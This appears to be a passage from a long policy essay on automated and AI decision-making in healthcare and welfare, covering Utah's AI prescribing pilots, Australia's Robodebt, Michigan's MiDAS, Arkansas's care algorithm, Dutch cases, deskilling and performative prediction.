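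The office also argued that other routes to a renewal use just as little information. In Utah, a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. But the office conceded that such comparisons are limited, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know her history. It also conceded that records matter most in long-term treatment, the kind Doctronic provides.

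The office maintained that a full record would add little protection because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it contradicts this in the same memorandum by proposing that patients on apixaban have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Nonalgorithmic identifies two more drugs on the list that need blood tests for safe use, the thyroid drug levothyroxine and a heart failure drug.

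The new rules are sensible in themselves. Before renewing a blood thinner, the chatbot would have to ask about bleeding, planned operations, and any recent decline in health that might indicate a stroke. It would refer the case to a doctor if an answer was worrying. The first supply would last 30 days, with a doctor's visit at about day 90. The office also wanted flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs removed from the list. The State of Utah later told the board that it had removed one drug, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two were removed.

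Liability was just as unclear. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would nearly always be $200. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement. It proposed deleting the first two provisions for AI renewals and waiving the limit. The state later listed updated terms among its improvements, but the *JAMA Internal Medicine* commentary, published on 31 August, still criticised terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

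The company carries malpractice insurance, and the signed agreement preserves a patient's right to sue. Each renewal names a prescriber, and the state promised in the agreement not to discipline that clinician merely for being named, as long as she had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This spares her from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it also means that the name on the bottle may belong to someone who never considered the case and whose licence is not at risk. The agreement also frees Doctronic from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, who might need it to prove what went wrong.

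### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah has approved more pilots since. Legion Health is allowed to renew some psychiatric drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same article, the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", where approval of one use quickly leads to many others. In October 2026 the state added three companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that August AI will refill drugs for stable adults, Expect Fitness will write exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments.

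Nolla's software goes further than Doctronic's because it starts treatment rather than continuing what a doctor has begun. It examines photographs of the patient's face, grades the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. Most of the possible harm is redness, dryness or peeling. The agreement excludes tablets and severe acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it also excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Doctors review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards each week for the next 400. They then check at least 10% once a month.

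If none of 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. This is weaker evidence than Doctronic's 250 would provide, but the state can reasonably accept it because peeling skin is less serious than a bleed in the brain. Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours and compare the AI's decisions with those of the reviewing doctors.

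Utah also seems to have learned from the first dispute. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This is closer to a real staged release, because someone has to review the results and decide they are good enough. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, remains opposed. He argues that an AI practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as a human, and doubts that these systems can.

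### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois, by contrast, prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic conversations with psychotherapy clients. The ban is part of the state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

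Therapy is a harder case for autonomous AI than a skin cream. A conversation has no fixed list of permitted actions, and the software may have no blood test or sensor reading to show that a remark has made a suicidal person worse. But Illinois's ban also prevents a supervised pilot like Utah's, so the state won't find out whether such a system could help people who can't get a therapist. Illinois also requires a therapist to review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts, but that review could become a formality, as review allegedly did at Cigna.

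## Automated decisions on welfare benefits

When Australia's welfare software found conflicting information about someone's income and the person did not resolve it, the software recorded a debt. Its default was an adverse decision, meaning one that takes something from a person or refuses them something. Doctronic's software, by contrast, has to pass a case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information about a prescription.

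The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared recipients' reported income with tax records for years. It used to pick about 20,000 files a year in which the two differed most and an overpayment seemed most likely. An officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required her employers to say what they had paid her and when. The Royal Commission's overview, which the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length, describes what replaced this:

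1. The department obtained from the tax office the income that each person's employers had declared for the year.
2. Software compared it with the income she had reported while on benefits.
3. If the two differed, a letter told her to go online and explain why.
4. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with her employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period under review. This is income averaging.
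5. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit she had received that fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment. The total became her debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.
6. The department took the money from her current benefits or, if she no longer received any, asked her to repay it. If she didn't respond, it could send debt collectors or seize her tax refund.

The first Robodebt plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years. It was the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people.

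### A false debt of A$2,600

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$13,000 in all, and then loses her job. She goes on benefits for the second half and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$13,000 that year, without giving the dates. The software divides the A$13,000 by 26 and records her income as A$500 every fortnight.

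Assume that the benefit rules ignore the first A$100 of income each fortnight (the free area) and reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar above that (the taper). An income of A$500 would then reduce her benefit by:

(500 − 100) × 0.50 = A$200 a fortnight

Over the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits, that comes to a debt of A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the penalty. She actually owes nothing. A man who earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year, but reported no income during his 13 fortnights on benefits, would receive the same bill:

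| | Woman who lost her job | Man who hid his earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earnings per fortnight in the rest of the year | A$1,000 | A$500 |
| Annual earnings | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |
| Debt from averaging | A$2,600 | A$2,600 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$2,600 |

No software could distinguish these two people using only their annual earnings. If the woman's employer had given the dates she worked, averaging her earnings over those dates would have assigned her no income while she was on benefits. But employers only had to specify the financial year. Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they needed it.

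### The recipient had to disprove the debt

A debt went ahead unless the recipient or, less often, an official stopped it. The department had good reason to expect that many recipients wouldn't manage this, because only about 40% of people had made contact in its 2015 pilots. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission concluded that, at full scale, this response rate would mean probably inaccurate debts in 60% of cases. The department introduced the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those whose income the online system had reviewed.

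Some people never received the letter, because the department wrote to addresses that were several years old. Others needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Even a truthful reply could create a debt. The woman in the example might confirm her employer's report of A$13,000 for the year because it was correct. The website gave no warning that the software would then spread that income over fortnights in which she had earned nothing.

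If recipients did not arrange repayment within 28 days of a debt notice, the system automatically began to reduce their benefits. The department also automatically generated most of its orders to seize tax refunds and bank savings. A long-serving employee warned in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The Commission knew of people who died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

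### Repayment

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that ministers approved in 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal. It found that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and found it lawful. It concluded that four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred were not corrupt.

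In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone, after its Solicitor-General advised that this was not enough to prove a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports that in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to Federal Court approval. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion and the number of people affected at more than 440,000. Murray and colleagues estimated in 2023, before the latest settlement, that the scheme had cost the government A$565 million, although it was meant to save A$1.7 billion.

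### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

An agency that finds fraud, rather than just an overpayment, accuses someone of dishonesty. A mismatch between two records can't establish dishonesty, since she may have misread a form or her employer may have made a mistake. Michigan's unemployment agency nevertheless automated fraud findings with a system called MiDAS, which produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions and that large fines had been imposed automatically, Bridge Michigan reports.

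News reports often say that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. Bridge Magazine attributes this figure to an internal state review of more than 20,000 fraud claims, so the error rate in the remaining cases may have been different. In the reviewed cases, 7% of MiDAS's fraud findings were correct, a positive predictive value about half that of the sepsis alert near Boston.

Even a system this inaccurate might have had some use as an adviser. An investigator who checked 14 flagged files would have found about one real case of fraud and could have closed the other 13 without accusing anyone. Because MiDAS acted on its own output, those 13 people faced fraud findings and fines. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a US$20 million settlement of a lawsuit alleging that the agency had seized people's property without due process.

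### Arkansas's home-care hours

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how much help disabled people on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, would get at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. According to Midpage, a legal research service, nurses had made these decisions for about 17 years and commonly awarded up to 56 hours a week. The state then introduced an algorithm that assigned each person to a tier with a fixed number of hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that the programme served about 8,800 people.

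People who sued the state said it had cut their hours of help by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). For someone with 56 hours a week, that would mean about four and a half hours a day instead of eight. The figure covers only those who sued, and some others in the programme may have gained hours. Wrongly cutting someone's help is harder to put right than a false debt, which Australia could refund, because missed help, such as getting out of bed, can't be given later.

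The cuts were also hard to challenge. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that senior officials testified they did not understand the algorithm. If nobody can explain why a woman is in a particular tier, she can't tell whether the mistake is in her answers, the rules or the code. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state had not given people adequate notice of the change. In May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule on its use.

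The state could not return to the old method. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told Arkansas that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The concern was reasonable, since two nurses may award different hours to people with the same needs. But fixed tiers can also be unfair, because they give the same hours to people whose needs differ in ways the algorithm does not measure.

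### Simple rules and learned models

These systems mostly used simple rules written by people, not machine learning. Anyone could have found the flaw in Robodebt by checking its calculations against one honest recipient's payslips. A machine-learning model might predict overpayments more accurately, but its mistakes would be harder to foresee, and an agency might have to examine thousands of cases to find a pattern in them.

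The lessons about an intervening role still apply to newer systems, because the harm came largely from what the agencies did with the output. Even if a far better model replaced income averaging, people who missed the letter would still get a bill for whatever debt it predicted. A clearer letter written by a language model would not help someone who had moved house and never received it.

### One mistake repeated in every case

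Caseworkers also make mistakes, perhaps more than software does. But their mistakes tend to be scattered, whereas a fault in software can affect every similar case. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims. Caseworkers get each one wrong with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. Alternatively, the agency can use a program that has a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Both methods produce 5,000 wrong decisions on average:

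| | Usual result | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | About 5,000 wrong decisions | About 5,200 |
| Program | None | 100,000 |

The difference shows in the standard deviation of the number of errors. For *n* cases with an error probability *p*, it is:

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between errors in any two cases. It is 0 for these caseworkers, which gives a standard deviation of 69, and 1 for the program, which gives about 21,800. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 2,200. Real caseworkers' errors are not fully independent, because caseworkers may share a prejudice or follow the same misleading manual. Still, some will probably notice that a rule makes no sense for the person in front of them.

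With Robodebt, the department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week, so a flaw could reach as many people in a week as it previously could in a year. So many people needed help that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff.

One advantage of a repeated error is that an agency can correct it for everyone at once. Australia could identify hundreds of thousands of people to refund because their debts had the same cause. But to do this, an agency has to treat a successful appeal as evidence about similar cases. Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of Robodebts because averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department complied with the tribunal's orders in those cases but continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

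### Automating approvals but not refusals

An agency can let software approve claims without letting it refuse them. Of 1,000 claims, perhaps 900 clearly meet the rules according to records the agency already has. The software pays these at once and sends the other 100 to caseworkers. If the agency would need 21 caseworkers to read all 1,000 files properly, it needs only three to read the 100.

If the software wrongly approves someone, the agency loses money and can look for such mistakes by auditing a sample of payments. A wrongful refusal harms the claimant, who may not know how to appeal. That is a reason to have a person decide refusals. Medicare's WISeR experiment similarly leaves refusals of treatment to clinicians.

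Under automatic approval, people whose circumstances don't fit the records, such as those with several casual jobs, will wait longer than everyone else. The agency may also demand a mistaken payment back years later, after the claimant has spent it in good faith. Automatic approval can therefore lead to a decision against the claimant, so it works best if the agency bears the cost of its own mistakes.

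### When automatic renewal removes people

American states have to check regularly whether people still qualify for Medicaid. Federal rules require them to try an automatic renewal first, using data they already hold, such as wage records. CMS (2023) calls this one of the strongest tools for keeping eligible people insured. If the data confirm that someone qualifies, her insurance continues without her having to do anything. Otherwise, the state sends her a form, and she can lose her insurance if she doesn't return it.

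In 2023 a programming error caused some states to cancel insurance that they should have renewed automatically. Family members can qualify under different income limits, so a state's data might show that a child still qualified but not whether her mother did. The software should have renewed the child's insurance and sent a form about the mother. In a letter to states, CMS (2023) warned that some were instead checking the household as a unit. They sent a form about everyone and removed the whole family if it wasn't returned. States had to restore coverage to half a million people, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated*.

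Paperwork was a wider problem that year, when states resumed these checks after the pandemic. Disability Scoop's *Feds Warn Medicaid Programs Against Wrongly Dropping Beneficiaries* reports that states had removed more than 5.5 million people by late August, 74% of them (about 4 million) for procedural reasons such as a missing form. Some of those 4 million had probably stopped qualifying, but states can't tell which ones from an unreturned form.

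Medicaid's automatic check was meant only to approve people, but those who failed it were refused by default. An agency that wants to automate only approvals has to decide what happens to everyone the software doesn't approve. It could keep paying until a caseworker has reviewed the case. That would mean paying for some people who no longer qualify, but it would protect a child whose mother never saw the form.

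### Germany's test of discretion

In Germany, by contrast, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no discretion or margin of judgement. An authority could therefore automate refusals as well as approvals, as long as the rules determine the outcome.

A ban on automating discretionary decisions would not have stopped Robodebt, because what someone earned in a fortnight is a question of fact. The requirement for a law might have stopped it, since Australian officials had advised that averaging income needed new legislation. In Arkansas, the ban would have protected the nurses' decisions only until the state replaced their discretion with fixed tiers assigned by rule.

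Most German welfare benefits fall under the Social Code, which has a looser rule. Section 31a of its tenth book permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also requires the authority to consider relevant facts a person provides that the automatic process would miss. That duty would have helped an Australian who had already sent in her payslips, but not one who never received the letter.

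### Whether an appeal reaches a person

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the process works, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The report also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government said it would consider both proposals, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

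An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argues that nothing has changed. It describes automated assessments in which a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment by the same system. If the piece is right, an appeal could correct a wrong answer on a form but not a fault in the system, because the fault would produce the same decision again. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Carney is more positive about the reforms made or planned since the inquiry. He thinks they protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

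### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the authorities wrongly pursued thousands of families for repayment. Its algorithm, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of data to identify welfare applications that might need investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, an employee then checked each flagged application. Smart Check was therefore advisory, although a flag could still lead to an investigation.

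When tests showed that the algorithm was biased, the city revised it and piloted it on real applications. The pilot still showed some bias, including against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city found the system neither fair nor effective enough, according to the Pulitzer Center's description of the 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

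The pilot was useful because Amsterdam acted on a bad result. Australia's pilots had also revealed a serious problem, but the department expanded Robodebt anyway. Amsterdam's result shows that an algorithm adjusted to remove bias in tests can still be unfair to new applicants. The city has abandoned the algorithm, but employees still have to choose which applications to investigate, and their choices may be biased too. The city would have to test those choices for bias before it could say which method treats applicants better.

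## How automated action changes an institution

Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check because it still employed people who knew how to choose applications for investigation. An agency that has automated that choice for fifteen years may have nobody left who can make it. Hartzog and Silbey (2025) go much further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press.

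One testable claim is that some years after an agency lets an AI system act, the agency's goals, staff, evidence and answerability have changed in ways nobody chose, and going back is slow or expensive. Goals are what the agency works towards in practice, such as clearing files, evidence is what can be learned from its records, and answerability is whether someone can explain a decision and change it. The claim is false for any agency that openly decided on the changes, or that could return to its old method within weeks at little expense.

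### From the counter to the code

Dutch students once applied for grants to officials who knew many of them personally and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. The officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, trace how computers replaced these officials:

1. In the 1960s computers stored information about students and printed the officials' decisions.
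2. Printing standard letters required standard categories of decision, and deciding by category required standard information about each student. Automating one step therefore forced the agency to standardise the steps before it.
3. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision, and in practice officials just pressed a button to accept it.
4. A law of 1986 set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, and the computer decided and printed the result. A person considered the case only if the student objected.
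5. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency's work shifted to maintaining its software and linking it to other agencies' records.

The computer advised at the third step and intervened at the fourth. Ministers and members of parliament had approved the laws and the spending, but Bovens and Zouridis found that nobody had explicitly debated whether the whole transformation was desirable. This is the best evidence in their study that an institution can change in ways nobody chose.

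They distinguish three kinds of agency:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in individual cases | Ample | Little | None |

In a system-level bureaucracy, discretion moves to the people who write the software, because they have to decide what vague terms in the law mean. The student grant agency's designers programmed a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every student in the country, not just those on one clerk's list. Few of those students could name the designer, and the staff who answer their complaints may get the blame for a rule they can't change.

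The software can also be too rigid. Until 1990, a Dutch driver who showed that a speed sign had been missing could get a prosecutor to reduce the fine. The Netherlands then adopted fixed penalties, which a central agency sent automatically from camera records, and the new law no longer allowed the reduction. At first the agency left its phone number off the penalty notices, much as Robodebt's letters later omitted the compliance team's phone number.

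Bovens and Zouridis do not argue for a return to the old officials. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that decisions in comparable agencies followed the law much better when software fully supported them. Most of the remaining errors arose where the software covered only part of a decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level agency may be the worst of the three. If so, an agency that keeps its officials but has them accept a computer's proposals may be as rigid as a fully automated one and less accurate.

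Their theory covers only large agencies that process thousands of cases under legal rules, and it works best where the rules have an if/then form. They leave open whether it extends to nursing, teaching or policing, so it applies more clearly to a benefit office than to a hospital ward. It is based on two detailed histories of agencies that did change, with no comparison agencies.

### Testing the theory on the Dutch childcare benefits affair

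Three years after their article appeared, the Dutch tax office began paying a new childcare benefit, and the way it ran the benefit looks like the rigidity they had warned about. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of minor mistakes. It also treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2024 that the government had acted illegally and been "blind to people".

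Suppose a mother receives €10,000 in childcare benefit in a year and can't prove that she paid €300 of her own share of the costs. The tax office would demand that she repay the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule might make her repay a few hundred euros.

The affair supports part of the theory. Whoever made dual nationality a risk factor changed the treatment of every parent with dual nationality, which is the kind of power Bovens and Zouridis attribute to designers. In *More than a digital system*, Giest and Klievink compare the Dutch case with Michigan's software for finding unemployment fraud and conclude that both changed officials' tasks and the structure of their organisations.

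But the cruellest part of the affair, the demand for full repayment, came from the tax office's reading of the law, not from software. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019, and an official working on paper would have sent the mother the same bill. The institution also still had people who could see what was wrong, but it failed to act on what they saw. Lower-level officials had noticed problems with the fraud checks long before the government acted.

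A model helped choose whom to check, but people had decided how harshly to treat those it selected, and politicians and the press had called for toughness on fraud. Hartzog and Silbey therefore blame the software for too much when they describe the affair, in a footnote, as AI falsely accusing 30,000 parents.

Bovens and Zouridis had recommended hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when it produces a plainly unjust result. Such clauses would have helped more than better software. Bovens and Zouridis also proposed that agencies publish their decision trees, that panels of clients review the results, and that parliament or its auditors check how designers translate laws into code. A published decision tree would have let outsiders see that a missing €300 led to a bill for €10,000.

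### Losing skills and staff

An institution can also lose the ability to do the work itself. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors began using software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

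Before doctors began using software that points out growths, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, with the software off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000 with a detected adenoma (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). One explanation is that doctors who get used to the software search less carefully without it.

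The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. The 648 patients examined without the software were not chosen at random and may have been less likely to have adenomas. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with the software) than in the first (795), so the doctors may have been more hurried.

The examinations done with the software on are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the 28.4% they had found before the centres had any software. In randomised trials, doctors have generally detected more adenomas with this kind of software. The lower rate therefore suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed, though it would also fit doctors having become less attentive in general.

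All the doctors in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Even if their skill did decline, a period without the software might restore it. But a trainee who has always had the software may never acquire the skill, and the study can't show how likely that is. The same question arises in child protection, where each year fewer of Allegheny County's hotline workers will have learned to read family records without a score.

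An agency that automates decisions can lose both staff and skill, and the loss of staff is easier to measure. A benefit agency that lets software approve 900 of its 1,000 daily claims may keep only three of its 21 caseworkers. If the software fails, those three can read 144 claims a day at ten minutes each, so the agency falls behind by 856 claims a day. After ten working days it has 8,560 unread claims. It could hire 18 more people, but the three caseworkers who would have to train them are already overwhelmed. Staff hired while the software is working also have few easy claims to learn on, because the software handles those.

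An advisory system is less likely to create this problem, since someone still has to decide each case. But if managers use the time it saves to halve the number of caseworkers, the agency comes to depend on the advice too.

### When acting on a prediction changes the data

A forecast that a patient will deteriorate can prompt a doctor to treat her and so prevent the deterioration. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people or systems act on it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues ask what happens if an organisation keeps retraining its model on data that the model has influenced.

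Call the model's settings θ, and call the data that appear once the organisation uses those settings D(θ). If ℓ measures the model's error on a case Z, the model θ* is performatively stable when:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

An organisation can use a model, collect the resulting data, retrain the model on them, and eventually get the same model back. Some models never reach that point.

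Suppose a group of similar patients has a 20% risk of a serious complication without treatment, and treatment halves it. A hospital's alert appears when the predicted risk is at least 15%, and doctors treat everyone it flags. The hospital retrains the model each year on the previous year's patients:

| Year | Predicted risk | Alert? | Complications per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Yes | 100 |
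| 2 | 10% | No | 200 |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 200 |

After the first year, only 10% of these patients have had a complication, so the retrained model predicts 10% and the alert stops. Doctors stop treating the patients, the risk returns to 20%, and the model is retrained to predict 20% again, which restarts the cycle. The model is wrong every year because its prediction determines whether doctors treat the patients, and treatment changes the risk. Every second year, 100 patients have a complication that treatment would have prevented.

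The cycle occurs at any alert threshold above 10% and up to 20%. If the threshold were 8%, a prediction of 10% would still trigger treatment, which would keep the risk at 10%, and the model would be stable. If the threshold were 25%, nobody would get treatment, and a prediction of 20% would be stable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if the data respond mildly enough to the model and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. In this example, "mildly enough" means that changing the prediction by one percentage point changes the true risk by less than one point. An alert with a fixed threshold breaks this condition, because moving the prediction from 14.9% to 15.1% cuts the true risk by ten points.

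Doctors who use their own judgement might respond more gradually. Suppose they treat a quarter of these patients when the prediction is 10%, half when it is 20%, and in proportion for other values. If *p* is the prediction, the share treated is *p* / 0.4, and the true risk is:

0.20 − 0.10 × (*p* / 0.4) = 0.20 − 0.25*p*

A stable model can be accurate and still be part of a bad arrangement. If the model first predicts a 20% complication rate, retraining changes the prediction to 15%, then 16.3%, then 15.9%, and it eventually settles at 16%. The prediction is then exactly right, since 16% of patients do have a complication, but doctors are treating only 40% of all patients. Of every 1,000 patients, 160 have a complication, compared with 100 if doctors treated everyone.

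A harmful model can even appear to improve. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, consider cancer patients whose doctors use predicted survival to decide who should get radiotherapy. Fast-growing tumours are more deadly, but they may also respond better to radiation. With invented numbers:

| Type of tumour | Alive after six months if everyone is treated | Alive after six months if only patients with slow-growing tumours are treated |
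|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Slow-growing | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

A model trained on the first column correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. If doctors then withhold treatment from them because it seems futile, 20 more of them die within six months. The gap in deaths between the two groups grows from 30 to 50, so the model appears to have become better at predicting who will survive.

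Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's predicted risks match the actual risks both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed anyone's outcome. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep the harmful radiotherapy model and discard the useful complication alert, because the alert's predicted risk of 20% looks too high once treatment prevents complications.

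When a hospital tunes a sepsis alert to its own patients, the data may include people whom doctors treated because of an earlier alert. The model may then learn that people with dangerous symptoms usually recover. Recording who received treatment helps only if some similar patients did not receive it. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the hospital has to estimate untreated risk from older records or by withholding alerts for a small random group. Withholding alerts is hard to justify if the treatment works.

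The opposite error can also occur. Child protection scores can help cause the removals they predict, and retraining the model on those removals would reinforce its scores.

### Working to the form

Once software acts on certain fields in a record, staff have a reason to spend their time on those fields. A social worker who has to complete 40 boxes before the system will release a care package may spend the whole visit on them and never ask why the client has stopped opening her curtains, even though nobody told staff to stop asking such questions.

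*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps that designers of fair algorithms can fall into. One is the "ripple effect trap", the failure to understand how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system it enters. For instance, a designer may test a score for bias using last year's cases, but workers may handle cases differently once they see the score.

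The Dutch student grant agency's goals changed in practice while its official purpose stayed the same. By the mid-1990s, its managers believed that it had become wholly focused on processing forms and that students had suffered as a result. Students complained in large numbers, and staff disliked their jobs, which had become conveyor-belt work.

Advice can have this effect too. Kenyan clinicians wrote longer notes when they had AI Consult. That may have improved care, since a clinician who has to write down a child's breathing rate has to count it first. But the longer notes also gave the software more to read, and a clinician can pass its checks by writing a good note about a patient she barely examined.

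The people an agency serves can change their behaviour as well. A jobseeker who learns that one answer puts him in a group that gets less help will give another answer next time. A mother who hears that drug treatment records are used to calculate a child protection score may decide against treatment, which keeps her score low but puts her child in more danger.

People who stay away are especially hard to detect, because the agency has no record of them. If 1,000 people apply for home care one year and 850 the next, demand may have fallen by 15%, or 150 people may have given up on an online form. The agency's data would look the same in both cases, and a model trained on that data would predict less need in the areas where the most people had given up.

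### Hartzog and Silbey's three premises

These mechanisms resemble parts of an argument by Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or law, and "organisation" to mean a particular hospital or court. A hospital could therefore keep all its staff while medicine as an institution decayed. They are concerned with AI that works as its designers intended, rather than with misuse. They argue from three premises that such AI leaves institutions unable to adapt or to command people's trust.

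Their first premise is that AI undermines expertise. When it is right, staff practise less and pass on less of what they know to their successors. When it is wrong, staff spend time finding and fixing its mistakes. The Polish study gives some support to the claim about practice. But the argument leaves out the benefit of AI being right. A clinician who avoids a treatment error because of a red alert has helped a patient, and she may also have learned something.

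The second premise is that AI "short-circuits" decision-making. It builds moral choices into software, where the people affected can't see or dispute them, and it removes the moments when someone might object. A patient whose insurer uses AI to refuse to pay her bills may learn only that her costs have gone up. In a footnote, Hartzog and Silbey accept a suggestion that AI moves human judgement more than it replaces it, for example from experts in health care to experts in coding. Bovens and Zouridis described a similar shift in 2002.

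The evidence for this premise is strongest in welfare. Senior officials in Arkansas testified that they did not understand the algorithm that set disabled people's hours of care. Yet software can also make rules easier to examine. Robodebt at least followed a formula that someone could check, while the Dutch official who gave girls smaller grants used no formula.

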